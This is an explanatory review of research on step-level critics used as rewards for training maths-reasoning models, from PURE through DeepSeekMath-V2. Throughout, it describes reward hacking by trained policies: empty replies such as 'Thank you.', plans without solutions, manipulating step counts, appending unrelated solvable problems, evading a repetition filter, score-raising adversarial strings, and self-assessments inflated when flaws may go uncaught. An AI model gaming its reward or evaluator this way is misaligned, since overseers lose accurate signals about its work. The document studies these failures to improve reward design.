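Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three planning steps and six solution steps. Under the sum, the planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The next step was correct and the critic scored it 0.90, but its credit was −0.17 because false steps came later. Under PURE's rule, all nine steps got negative credit, with the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first false step.

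In practice PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight before the usual summing:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Steps with lower scores get larger weights, and a small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest-scoring step. With T = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, D4 gets 98% of the weight and D as a whole gets a reward of −0.59. The rest of the training code stays the same.

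### PURE's training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic, using PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best open step critic in the benchmark's original comparison. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight responses per problem. One run per policy used only an answer check, another used only step scores, and a third used step scores on every problem plus an answer check on a random tenth of them, about 800. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

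| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check on all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answer check on a tenth | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as the answer check, and reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two did best on all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined run averaged 53.3%, but most of its lead comes from AMC23, a competition set of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two runs 60.0%. Without AMC23, it averages 46.0%, and the other two 45.3% and 45.4%. On the other two models, the combination still leads by more than two points without AMC23.

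The figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't reflect any later breakdown. Every run trained on step scores alone broke down. In the main one, the share of right answers fell sharply after training step 270, but a developer with no answer key would have seen only the reward from the step scores, which kept rising.

Training with the summed rule broke down at step 25, whether or not the run included the 800 checkable answers. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The minimum-rule runs used the same critic and problems, so the formula made a difference.

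### Plans, giant steps and "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacks they saw into three types. Under the summed rule, the policy wrote plans without solutions, as expected from the arithmetic. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use, but never put in a number. In the last step, it told the reader to add the results "to arrive at the final numerical value".

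Another hack came from the baseline, the group average that training subtracts from a response's reward. In one version, the team subtracted the group's average step reward once for every step. If a solution's minimum score is 0.5 and the average step reward is 0.1, the solution nets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 when written as one step, 0.2 as three steps, and −0.5 as ten. The training code separated steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, and the critic then gave the whole solution one score instead of checking each step. In one example, the policy worked through a triangle problem in a single block and answered √545 instead of 30. The team fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

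The last type ended every run that relied on step scores alone. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The critic reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score as an opening step, and the critic never marks the response down for lacking a solution.

Taking the minimum does not prevent this. If the critic gives "Thank you." a score of 0.9, that reply's minimum is 0.9, while the correct solution C has a minimum of 0.5. The three planning steps of D would also beat C if the policy stopped there. Under the minimum, adding safe steps earns no bonus and cannot offset a false step, but a response with only safe steps still scores well. The answer check on 800 problems prevented the collapse in the main run, since "Thank you." never matches an answer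 key.

The answer check can also reward bad responses. In a further run, Cheng and colleagues kept the mixed reward but doubled the weight of the step scores. Training went well until step 360, and all the long, repetitive responses were marked wrong. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses reached the right answer and passed the check. By step 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. The team blames these responses for the collapse, because passing them rewarded repetition and the step critic, which had seen no such text in training, failed to give it low scores.

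The timing supports that explanation. The team also tested it directly, using a script to detect repetition and giving the responses it caught no credit for a right answer. This did not help much, because the policy had begun to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the script missed. The test therefore neither confirms nor rules out the explanation, but it does show the policy getting around a rule added to stop an earlier hack.

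### Four reward formulas and their exploits

Cheng and colleagues suggested that a critic might avoid some of these failures by writing out its judgement. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter critic of this kind on step labels produced by repeated automatic checks, without an answer key. The critic writes a reason and a mark for each step, then outputs yes or no for whether the final answer is correct. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems and tried four ways of turning the critic's output into a reward.

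| Reward | How it works | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 1 for yes, 0 for no | Adding a different problem that the policy can solve |
| Verdict and step average | 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps marked right | Splitting the work into many steps |
| Selective advantage | Uses the verdict, but drops the credit for steps whose marks point the other way | Splitting the work into many steps |
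| Global step reward | 80% of the credit from the verdict, 20% from step marks divided by the number of steps | Putting everything in one step |

The first exploit was the most damaging. In one example, the policy had to find how many minutes a walk takes. The correct answer is 204, but the policy answered 2.5 and then multiplied a small matrix by −½, which the problem hadn't called for. The critic found the correct matrix calculation at the end and gave the whole response the full reward of 1. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward approached its maximum and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format rule that needs no answer key. Under this rule, a response gets no reward unless it has exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

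Splitting steps raises the reward because the step average is the share of steps that are correct. With one false step out of five, that share is 0.8. If the policy divides the other four steps into nine, the share rises to 0.9 and the reward rises by 0.04. When the critic gives every response in a group the same verdict, that small difference alone decides the ranking, and GRPO magnifies it. At training step 80, the policy solved a number problem in 19 steps. By training step 270 it took 39, with separate steps for remarks such as what the notation means. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, so checking only the answer would miss the change. Over the whole run, though, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

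Selective advantage is meant to avoid rewarding false steps in successful solutions and punishing sound steps in failed ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it led to even more splitting. As solutions grew longer, the critic became less able to judge them and marked only a few steps wrong, so the method had almost nothing left to filter.

The global step reward, which the team took from earlier work by Zha and colleagues, pushed the policy the other way. Each correct step in a solution of *K* steps earns 1/*K*, so a fully correct solution earns 1 in total however it is divided. But the formula subtracts the average step reward, μ, once per step, then divides by the standard deviation, σ. The credit from the step marks for the opening step is

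(1 − *K*μ)/σ

If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.9/σ and a five-step solution gets 0.5/σ. The policy therefore wrapped its whole solution in a single pair of step tags. The same fault made PURE's policy stop writing blank lines.

With the format rule in place, the final verdict worked well as a reward. Average accuracy on three tests (500 MATH problems and the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025) was 41.1%, compared with 38.0% for training on an answer key. When the team averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the critic-trained policy was ahead on all six of the team's tests, so the lead isn't just luck on a few small tests. Random rewards left accuracy at the starting level of 29.7%, so the gain did not come from training on arbitrary rewards. Selective advantage reached 44.0%, which suggests that step marks can improve accuracy further if the policy can't gain reward by changing the number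 of steps.

Another comparison kept the same verdict formula but used a critic that marked the steps without giving reasons. The policy trained with it reached 34.0% accuracy, seven points below the policy trained with the critic that gave reasons. Yet the critic without reasons had scored slightly higher on ProcessBench, at 67.5 against 65.7. How well a critic found errors in a fixed set of solutions was therefore a poor guide to how useful its verdicts would be in training.

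### Making the step rewards add up to a chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw another reward hack when they trained policies on ordinary step critics. Rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and repetitive. Nothing in the critics' scoring penalized repeating a true statement. The team traced the problem to critics that score each step separately, or that compare steps without relating them to the final answer.

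Their alternative, Conditional Reward Modeling, asks the critic for *h*(*t*), the probability that the reasoning first goes irrecoverably wrong at step *t*, given that it was still on course before. The chance of getting through all *T* steps and reaching the right answer is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for step *t* is log(1 − *h*(*t*)). The logarithm turns the product of the 1 − *h*(*t*) terms into a sum, so the step rewards add up to log *S*(*T*), where *S*(*T*) is the critic's estimated probability that the solution will succeed.

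This formula sums the step rewards, which Cheng and colleagues oppose in their paper's title, but no step can earn more than zero, so padding cannot raise the total. If the critic assigns a 2% risk to every step, five steps give a success estimate of 90% and a total reward of −0.10, while fifty steps give an estimate of 36% and a total of −1.01.

Under the formula alone, "Thank you." would still score close to zero, the highest possible total, because it is a single step with a low estimated risk. Any protection has to come from the critic's training. Zhang and colleagues train the critic to give a high S(T) to solutions with right answers and a low S(T) to those with wrong answers, and to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. They use the *Math-Shepherd* data, whose labels depend on known answers, so the method needs an answer key to train the critic even when it uses none to train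 the policy.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 57,000 problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The first three rewards below used no answer check while training the policy.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step critic | 36.9% |
| PURE, step scores only | 42.2% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 48.5% |
| Answer check only | 43.7% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling and answer check | 49.7% |

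The policy trained with the new critic kept improving during training and did not start repeating itself. The comparison with the ordinary critic is fairly well matched, because both critics learned from the same data. Nearly half of the policy's lead over the one trained with the answer check comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also appeal to a reward-shaping theorem, which shows that adding a certain kind of intermediate reward to a task's true reward doesn't change which policy is best. The theorem applies when an answer check supplies the true reward. Without one, the step rewards are the only reward, and training maximises the critic's own estimate of success. If the critic is wrong about some kind of text, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

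### The formula, the critic and the answer key

Cheng and colleagues' diagnosis explains several of the failures. Changing the formula while keeping the same critic stopped the policy from planning without solving. A different baseline fixed the problem of the single giant step, and using the verdict without the step average removed the incentive to split the work. In these cases, even if the critic had marked every step correctly, the policy would still have increased its reward by changing the form of its solutions.

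However, *Logs of PURE*, the project's training logs, weakens the case against summing. It reports that the summed rule also trained stably when the team supplied answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800. The summed rule then reached an average of 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum rule with the same answers. So the summed rule led to collapse when too few problems had answers, but with enough answers the choice of rule made little difference.

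We can't tell from the logs how many checked answers are enough. With the minimum rule, average accuracy was 48.3% with 80 checked answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. AMC23 again has a large effect on the averages, and differences of this size between single runs could be chance. The result with 80 answers is slightly below the 49.3% from step scores alone, so checking such a small share of answers brought no visible gain in accuracy.

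No credit formula in these experiments stopped the empty replies. Cheng and colleagues call that failure inevitable with their kind of critic, and the 800 checked answers were the only fix they tested. Another possible fix is a format rule, which PURE did not use. Rahman and colleagues' rule gives "Thank you." no reward because it contains no marked answer. But such a rule only forces the policy to give an answer, so something still has to judge whether the answer is right.

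Each of the more successful rewards had a part tied to whether the final answer was correct. PURE's mixed runs used an answer key for some problems, Rahman and colleagues used the critic's verdict on the final answer, and Conditional Reward Modeling used a critic trained to predict success. The last two worked without an answer key in the policy's training, which counts against DeepSeek's claim that rewarding steps with a model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. However, they still depend on a model's estimate of correctness.

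Rahman and colleagues saw how such an estimate can fail when they tried a simpler substitute for the answer key. They treated the most common answer among the policy's 16 solutions as correct and rewarded solutions that agreed with it. For about 150 training steps, accuracy kept pace with that of a policy trained on the real answer key. Then it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

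## Do step critics reward sound logic or fluent mathematics?

The policies that Cheng, Rahman and their colleagues trained raised their rewards mostly by changing how much they wrote or where they divided it into steps. A policy might also write a complete solution that sounds like good mathematics but is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics reward such solutions. They edited existing solutions to see which changes affected the scores, and then trained policies on the scores alone.

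### Edits to the wording and edits to the logic

Tiwari and colleagues built a benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, from solutions in ProcessBench, where experts have marked the first error. They had GPT-4o edit the solutions in eight ways, producing thousands of before-and-after pairs. Four kinds of edit reword a step, lengthen it, shorten it, or reorder its clauses without changing its meaning. The other four, which should lower the score, pair the solution with a different question, change the numbers in the question, add a false assumption to the reasoning, or delete the question. In one example, a solution works out how far Jeff walks to a job 3 miles away, but the edited question says the job is 8 miles away.

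Two open 7-billion-parameter critics scored the pairs. The Qwen critic, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built, looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score is its lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so a solution's score is its last step score. The table gives the mean change in score after each edit.

| Edit | Qwen critic | Skywork critic |
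|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had almost no effect on either critic's scores. The damaging edits had uneven effects, and the paper is inconsistent about which critic misses which edits. According to the main text, Skywork "reliably penalizes" solutions paired with the wrong question, with most changes near −0.8, while the Qwen critic largely fails to detect the mismatch. In the table, however, the Qwen critic has the larger average drop. Its mean of −0.32 and standard deviation of 0.35 would arise if just over half of the mismatched solutions lost nothing and the rest lost about 0.7,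 which is close to the text's description. Skywork's figures don't fit the description, because with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of the changes can be as low as −0.8.

False assumptions raise a similar problem. According to an appendix caption, the Qwen critic misses them, but the table shows an average score drop of 0.78. The main text describes a split, with many scores falling by 1 and many others hardly moving. The mean of −0.78 and standard deviation of 0.35 would fit this split if the critic missed about one false assumption in six and lowered the score by about 0.94 for each of the others.

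A small drop in score is not always a mistake. The paper's example of a false assumption is a sentence, added to a solution about remainders, that assumes *a* and *b* are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, the answer is still right, and a critic that estimates the chance of a right answer need not lower its score. Some of Skywork's apparent insensitivity to false assumptions may therefore come from what it was built to predict. The checks on the benchmark would not catch many such cases, because GPT-4o verified that each assumption was present, and the researchers reviewed by hand only the pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5.

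### Consistency is more than fluency

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step critics are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their own table contains evidence against calling them fluency detectors. Changing the numbers in a question lowered the Qwen critic's score by 0.85 on average, even though the solution remained exactly as fluent.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes critics in a way that fits the table better. In its experiments, a smaller Skywork critic, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose among 16 solutions to each problem from four mathematics tests. Average accuracy was 64.4% without a critic, 66.5% with one, and 66.1% when the critic could not see the question, so most of the gain remained without the question. Replacing the numbers in the question changed the critic's scores more than deleting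 the whole question did.

On this account, the critic checks whether a solution is internally consistent. This is part of checking a proof, and it works quite well for selecting solutions because a solution usually repeats the figures it needs. But such a critic will find little wrong with a solution that misreads the problem and then reasons consistently.

Layout can also affect a critic's score, even when wording does not. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the number and order of steps in 4,687 solutions without changing the answers. Adding steps that only restated earlier ones raised the Qwen critic's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions. Reordering steps that did not depend on each other raised a Skywork critic's score by more than 10% in 30.2%.

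These increases are relative, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts, and the rates may overstate how far the scores moved. But the edits did make the scores less informative, lowering their correlation with correctness from 0.434 to 0.345 for the Qwen critic and from 0.412 to 0.297 for Skywork.

Whether padding raises a solution's overall score also depends on how a developer combines the step scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their mean is 0.7. Adding two restatements that score 0.9 each lifts the mean to 0.78, while the minimum stays at 0.3. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum for the Qwen critic, which may be one reason why extra words made so little difference in their test. They suggest that these critics have largely overcome the biases towards length and style found in older reward models. That seems premature, given Shihab and colleagues' results and methods such as *CoLD*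 (2025), which is designed to remove the effect of length from step scores.

### Two training runs on very hard problems

For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, with the critic's score as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork critic, and the other used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic.

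With the Skywork critic, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the same problems stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or roughly one problem out of 30. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

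The policy in the PURE experiments also ended up writing no mathematics, only "Thank you.", but the researchers had trained its critic themselves. The critic here was among the best open models at finding errors. That skill gives no protection against a response that has no errors because it has no mathematics. This second failure also has little to do with fluency, because the policy learned that leaving out the mathematics was safe.

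A larger policy can fail in a similar way. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on step scores started correct derivations but didn't finish them, and the critic still gave them high rewards. Adding a reward for verified answers did not necessarily improve final accuracy or delay the hacking. This is less encouraging than the result in PURE, where 800 problems with checked answers were enough to prevent the collapse in the main run.

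### How much of the gain was style

Accuracy alone can't show what the policy learned in the Skywork run. It might have learned to reason better, though not well enough to solve AIME problems, or it might have learned phrases that the critic scores highly. To find out which, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. A gain in score from better reasoning should survive the rewording, while a gain from phrasing should disappear.

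| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

The calculation is short:

Gain from training: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

Part lost after rewording: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169, which is 0.169 / 0.395 = 43% of the gain

Part kept after rewording: 0.472 − 0.246 = 0.226, which is 57% of the gain

Tiwari and colleagues call the first part style and the second part content. The 43% figure holds only if rewording removes the policy's style and does nothing else. Rewording could also lower a score by introducing small mistakes or by replacing the policy's phrasing with wording that the critic happens to penalize. The natural control would be to reword the untrained policy's solutions too, but the comparison doesn't include this.

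The earlier edits give a rough estimate of this effect. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by 0.02 on average with the larger Skywork critic. If rewording as such accounted for the same amount of the 0.169, the share due to style would be 0.149 / 0.395, or 38%. If it accounted for 0.05, the share would be 30%.

The calculation could also err in the opposite direction. A reworded solution keeps its number of steps, notation and apparent complexity. If the critic rewards these features, the calculation counts them as content, and 43% is too low.

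"Content" here means whatever survives the rewording, including wrong reasoning. The Skywork critic's last score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so a mean of 0.472 would imply that nearly half of the reworded solutions were right. But the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems it had trained on, so correct solutions can't account for most of the gain that survived. That gain could come from consistent numbers, an advanced-looking method or a definite final answer, the kinds of feature that Xu and colleagues found to affect this critic's scores. Some of it could also come from better reasoning that didn't reach a correct answer. Someone would have to mark the steps to find out.

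### Why wording mattered after training

The rewording test seems to contradict the first experiment. Rewording changed the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 but lowered those of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169.

Part of the explanation may be that the critics were different. Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork critic but trained the policy against the version with 1.5 billion, and they found the smaller one much easier to fool. In a separate test, they searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string lifted the smaller critic's average from 0.237 to 0.954 on eight solutions, and from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to problems from the following year. On those later problems, the best string for the larger Skywork critic only raised its average from 0.320 to 0.389. The Qwen critic's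 average fell slightly with the longest string. (It then gave full marks to a policy that wrote one empty sentence, so resisting this attack says little about resisting training.)

Even with a single critic, the two results could both be right. The first experiment measures the average effect of rewordings that nobody chose for their scores, so small increases and decreases mostly cancel out. Reinforcement learning keeps the rewordings that raise the score. A phrase that adds 0.01 would not show up in the table of edits, but seventeen such habits, if their effects added up, would add 0.17, about the amount that the trained policy lost. Rewording would then undo many of them at once. A test of random edits therefore poorly predicts what a policy will find when it searches for a higher score.

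### A severe test of two critics

The training runs were likely to fail because a policy this small almost never solves an AIME problem, so its groups of responses contained hardly any correct solutions for the critic to score highly. The ranking then depended on whatever other features raised the critic's scores. On easier problems, the groups would at least include some sound solutions to rank against polished wrong ones. In PURE's main run, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on step scores for MATH problems improved from 39.5% to 49.3% before it broke down.

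The runs show how far the reward can separate from accuracy when a policy has almost no way to earn it through sound reasoning, but not how much style distorts training on problems the policy can solve. Two critics are too few to generalize about step critics, especially since these two failed in different ways. The 43% figure applies to only one of them, on one set of problems.

### Correcting the score during a search

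One proposed remedy adjusts the critic's scores without changing the critic itself. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, studied beam search, in which a policy proposes several next steps, the critic scores them and only the best partial solutions continue. In one of their examples, a step stated that *x* was at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The critic gave this step a score of 0.973, and the search ended in a wrong answer.

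They suspect that wrong steps can score high because of features that tend to appear in highly rated steps but have nothing to do with correctness, such as stock phrases or step length. To find these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the critic's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They then compared high-scoring wrong steps with all other steps and picked out the features whose activity differed most.

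When the adjusted critic scores a new step, it does so several times, with each suspect feature set to a range of values. The final score is an average:

adjusted score = Σ P(z) × (critic's score with the feature set to z)

where P(z) is how often the value z occurs in the data. Suppose a feature is on in 20% of steps, and a step would score 0.95 with it on and 0.55 with it off. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63, whether or not the step actually has the feature. Writing in the favoured style no longer brings a bonus.

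Song and colleagues tried this with two critics and three policies. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations, on average from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Adjusting randomly chosen features barely changed the scores, so the choice of feature mattered.

The correction is small, though, lowering the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average. A step scored at 0.973 would still score about 0.93, so the method mainly helps when a sound alternative scores almost as high. The chosen features may also not be matters of style. A feature could stand out in wrong, high-scoring steps simply because it is common in all high-scoring steps, including correct ones. And the policies were never trained on the adjusted score, so the experiments did not test whether they would learn to exploit other features that the correction does not penalize.

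### Teaching the critic to mark down plausible errors

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A critic that learns from such data to label one step at a time tends to pass too many steps. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step errors, also found that critics often favour positive scores. There, the Qwen critic passed 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the wrong ones.

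Their method, PRISM, trains the critic on pairs. Both steps in a pair follow the same partial solution, one of them correct and the other not, and the training loss is

−log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step)

This is the formula for learning from preferences, applied to steps, so only the gap between the two scores counts.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step. In the pens problem, "75 ÷ 5 = 15" is true, but straight after "7 × 12 = 84" it skips the subtraction, so it would count as wrong. These examples are hard because the step is relevant and correct in itself. They might also train the critic to penalize solutions that leave out an easy step.

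Training then moves from pairs the critic separates easily to harder ones. It leaves out pairs in which the critic scores the wrong step higher, because they make training unstable, even though they are the clearest cases of the fault the method is meant to fix. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead seeks out such cases by training a second model to write errors the critic will miss, while the critic learns to catch them. It reports accuracy 3.4 percentage points above the strongest other critic tested.

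| Critic on PRMBench | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen critic | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Further training on single steps, with the added examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Training on pairs, without the added examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra examples helped little when the critic still judged one step at a time. They helped a lot with pairs, but the critic then rejected three times as many correct steps.

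Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade. Consider a critic that only passes or fails whole solutions and a developer who picks one of those it passes. If a share *p* of the policy's solutions is right, and the critic passes a share α of the wrong ones and rejects a share β of the right ones, then the chance of picking a right solution approaches

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

as the number of samples grows. With no false passes, α is zero and the limit is 1 for any β below 1, so rejecting good solutions only means that the developer needs more samples. With any false passes, the limit is below 1 however many samples there are.

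But when a critic makes both kinds of error, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the limit. As an illustration, suppose a policy is correct 20% of the time and the step error rates from PRMBench apply to whole solutions. The limit would then be 26% for the original critic and 32% for PRISM. It would be 35% if PRISM had cut the false passes without rejecting any correct solutions.

The trade-off looks less favourable on ProcessBench. After its last reported round of training, PRISM found the error in 58.5% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the error-free ones, down from 85.5%. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, hardly changed on MATH, and fell by one to two points on the two Olympiad-level sets. Agrawal and colleagues report better results, though, when the critic selects solutions or guides a search, with selection improving accuracy by as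 much as 33%.

They also used each critic to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO:

| Test | Trained with the original critic | Trained with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

PRISM was clearly the better reward on GSM8K and AMC, and slightly worse on two of the harder tests. The table has no row for the policy before training, so we can't tell whether either critic improved it. PRISM may have lowered the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, only by less than the other critic did. The policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 42.5% after training with PRISM. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen policy with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 60.9% when the original Qwen critic guided its search. The search accounts for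 some of that score, and the two policies may have differed in their earlier training. But one would expect the larger policy to do better, because the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model a mathematics score of 41.0, compared with 26.3 for the smaller one.

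## Grading whole proofs, and checking the grader: DeepSeekMath-V2

The experiments so far all used problems with a final answer, so researchers could see when accuracy fell while the critic's scores rose. They can't make that comparison with proofs, because every attempt to prove, for example, that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same true statement, and any errors are in the argument before it.

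DeepSeek avoided learned critics for reasoning problems when it trained R1, but in November 2025 it presented a system built around one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write proofs that score well with a critic, and experts gave the policy's best proofs gold-medal marks on two school olympiads. This is probably the strongest case so far for using a critic as the reward. The critic, which the team calls a verifier, reads the whole proof without a reference solution, writes a critique and gives one score instead of marking each step.

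### Grading the proofs, then grading the critiques

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematical experts graded a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The PURE policy earned high step scores by replying "Thank you.", but that reply would get 0 under this rubric because it doesn't address the problem.

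The critic learned to reproduce these grades through GRPO, with the reward

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's grade and s′ is the critic's. R_format is 1 if the response contains a critique and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the critic gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert graded 0, the critic's reward is 0.5.

This reward doesn't check whether the faults described in a critique are real. Suppose a proof divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, and the expert gives it 0. One critique identifies this error, while another describes a missing base case in the induction, although the proof uses no induction. Both end with a score of 0, so both earn the full reward. A critic trained this way can grade accurately while inventing faults, and its critiques then don't help anyone repair the proof.

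To prevent this, experts also graded the critiques, on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied its score into the critic's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The critique about the division still earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while the one about the missing base case earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

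With the extra check, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back for validation, while the critic's grades for the proofs were as accurate as before. Because the critic was trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, some of the rise could be reward hacking. Fresh expert grades for both sets of critiques would have settled this, but the paper gives none.

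### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

At first, the policy's reward was just the critic's score for its proof. On hard problems the policy rarely gets a whole proof right on the first try, so it has to find and fix its own mistakes. But when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws.

The team therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After the proof Y, the policy writes a critique of it, Z, and gives itself a score s′. The critic, which by this stage can also do the meta-verifier's job, grades both parts:

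R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

R_Y is s, the critic's score for the proof. If a proof has a small gap and the critic scores it 0.5, a policy that describes the gap accurately and also gives itself 0.5 gets a reward of 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.62. The table compares this case with others.

| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Quality of the self-assessment | Reward |
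|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy earns a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. The prompt includes the grading rubric and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

However, the formula rewards agreement with the critic, which is only the same as honesty if the critic is right. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the critic catches with probability *p*, and that a self-assessment gets full marks for quality when its score matches the critic's. The expected rewards are:

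Claiming that the proof is perfect: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

Admitting the flaw: (1 − *p*) × 0.76 + *p* × 0.24 = 0.76 − 0.52*p*

The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, so the policy gains by admitting a flaw only if the critic would catch it more than half the time. If the flaw is subtler than that, the policy gets more reward on average by praising its own proof.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using problems with known answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter policy judged its own work as it went along, and earned a reward when its verdict on the final answer matched the answer key. Before this training, the policy accepted 98.8% of its right answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 89.8% and caught 42.6%. A version trained without the reward for accurate verdicts caught 21.2% of its wrong answers, so the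 reward accounted for much of the improvement. Even with a perfect answer key to train against, the policy still approved more than half of its wrong answers.

### New labels without experts

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the critic needs new training examples to keep up. Having experts grade them all would be slow, so the team gradually automated the labelling:

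1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several verdicts on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
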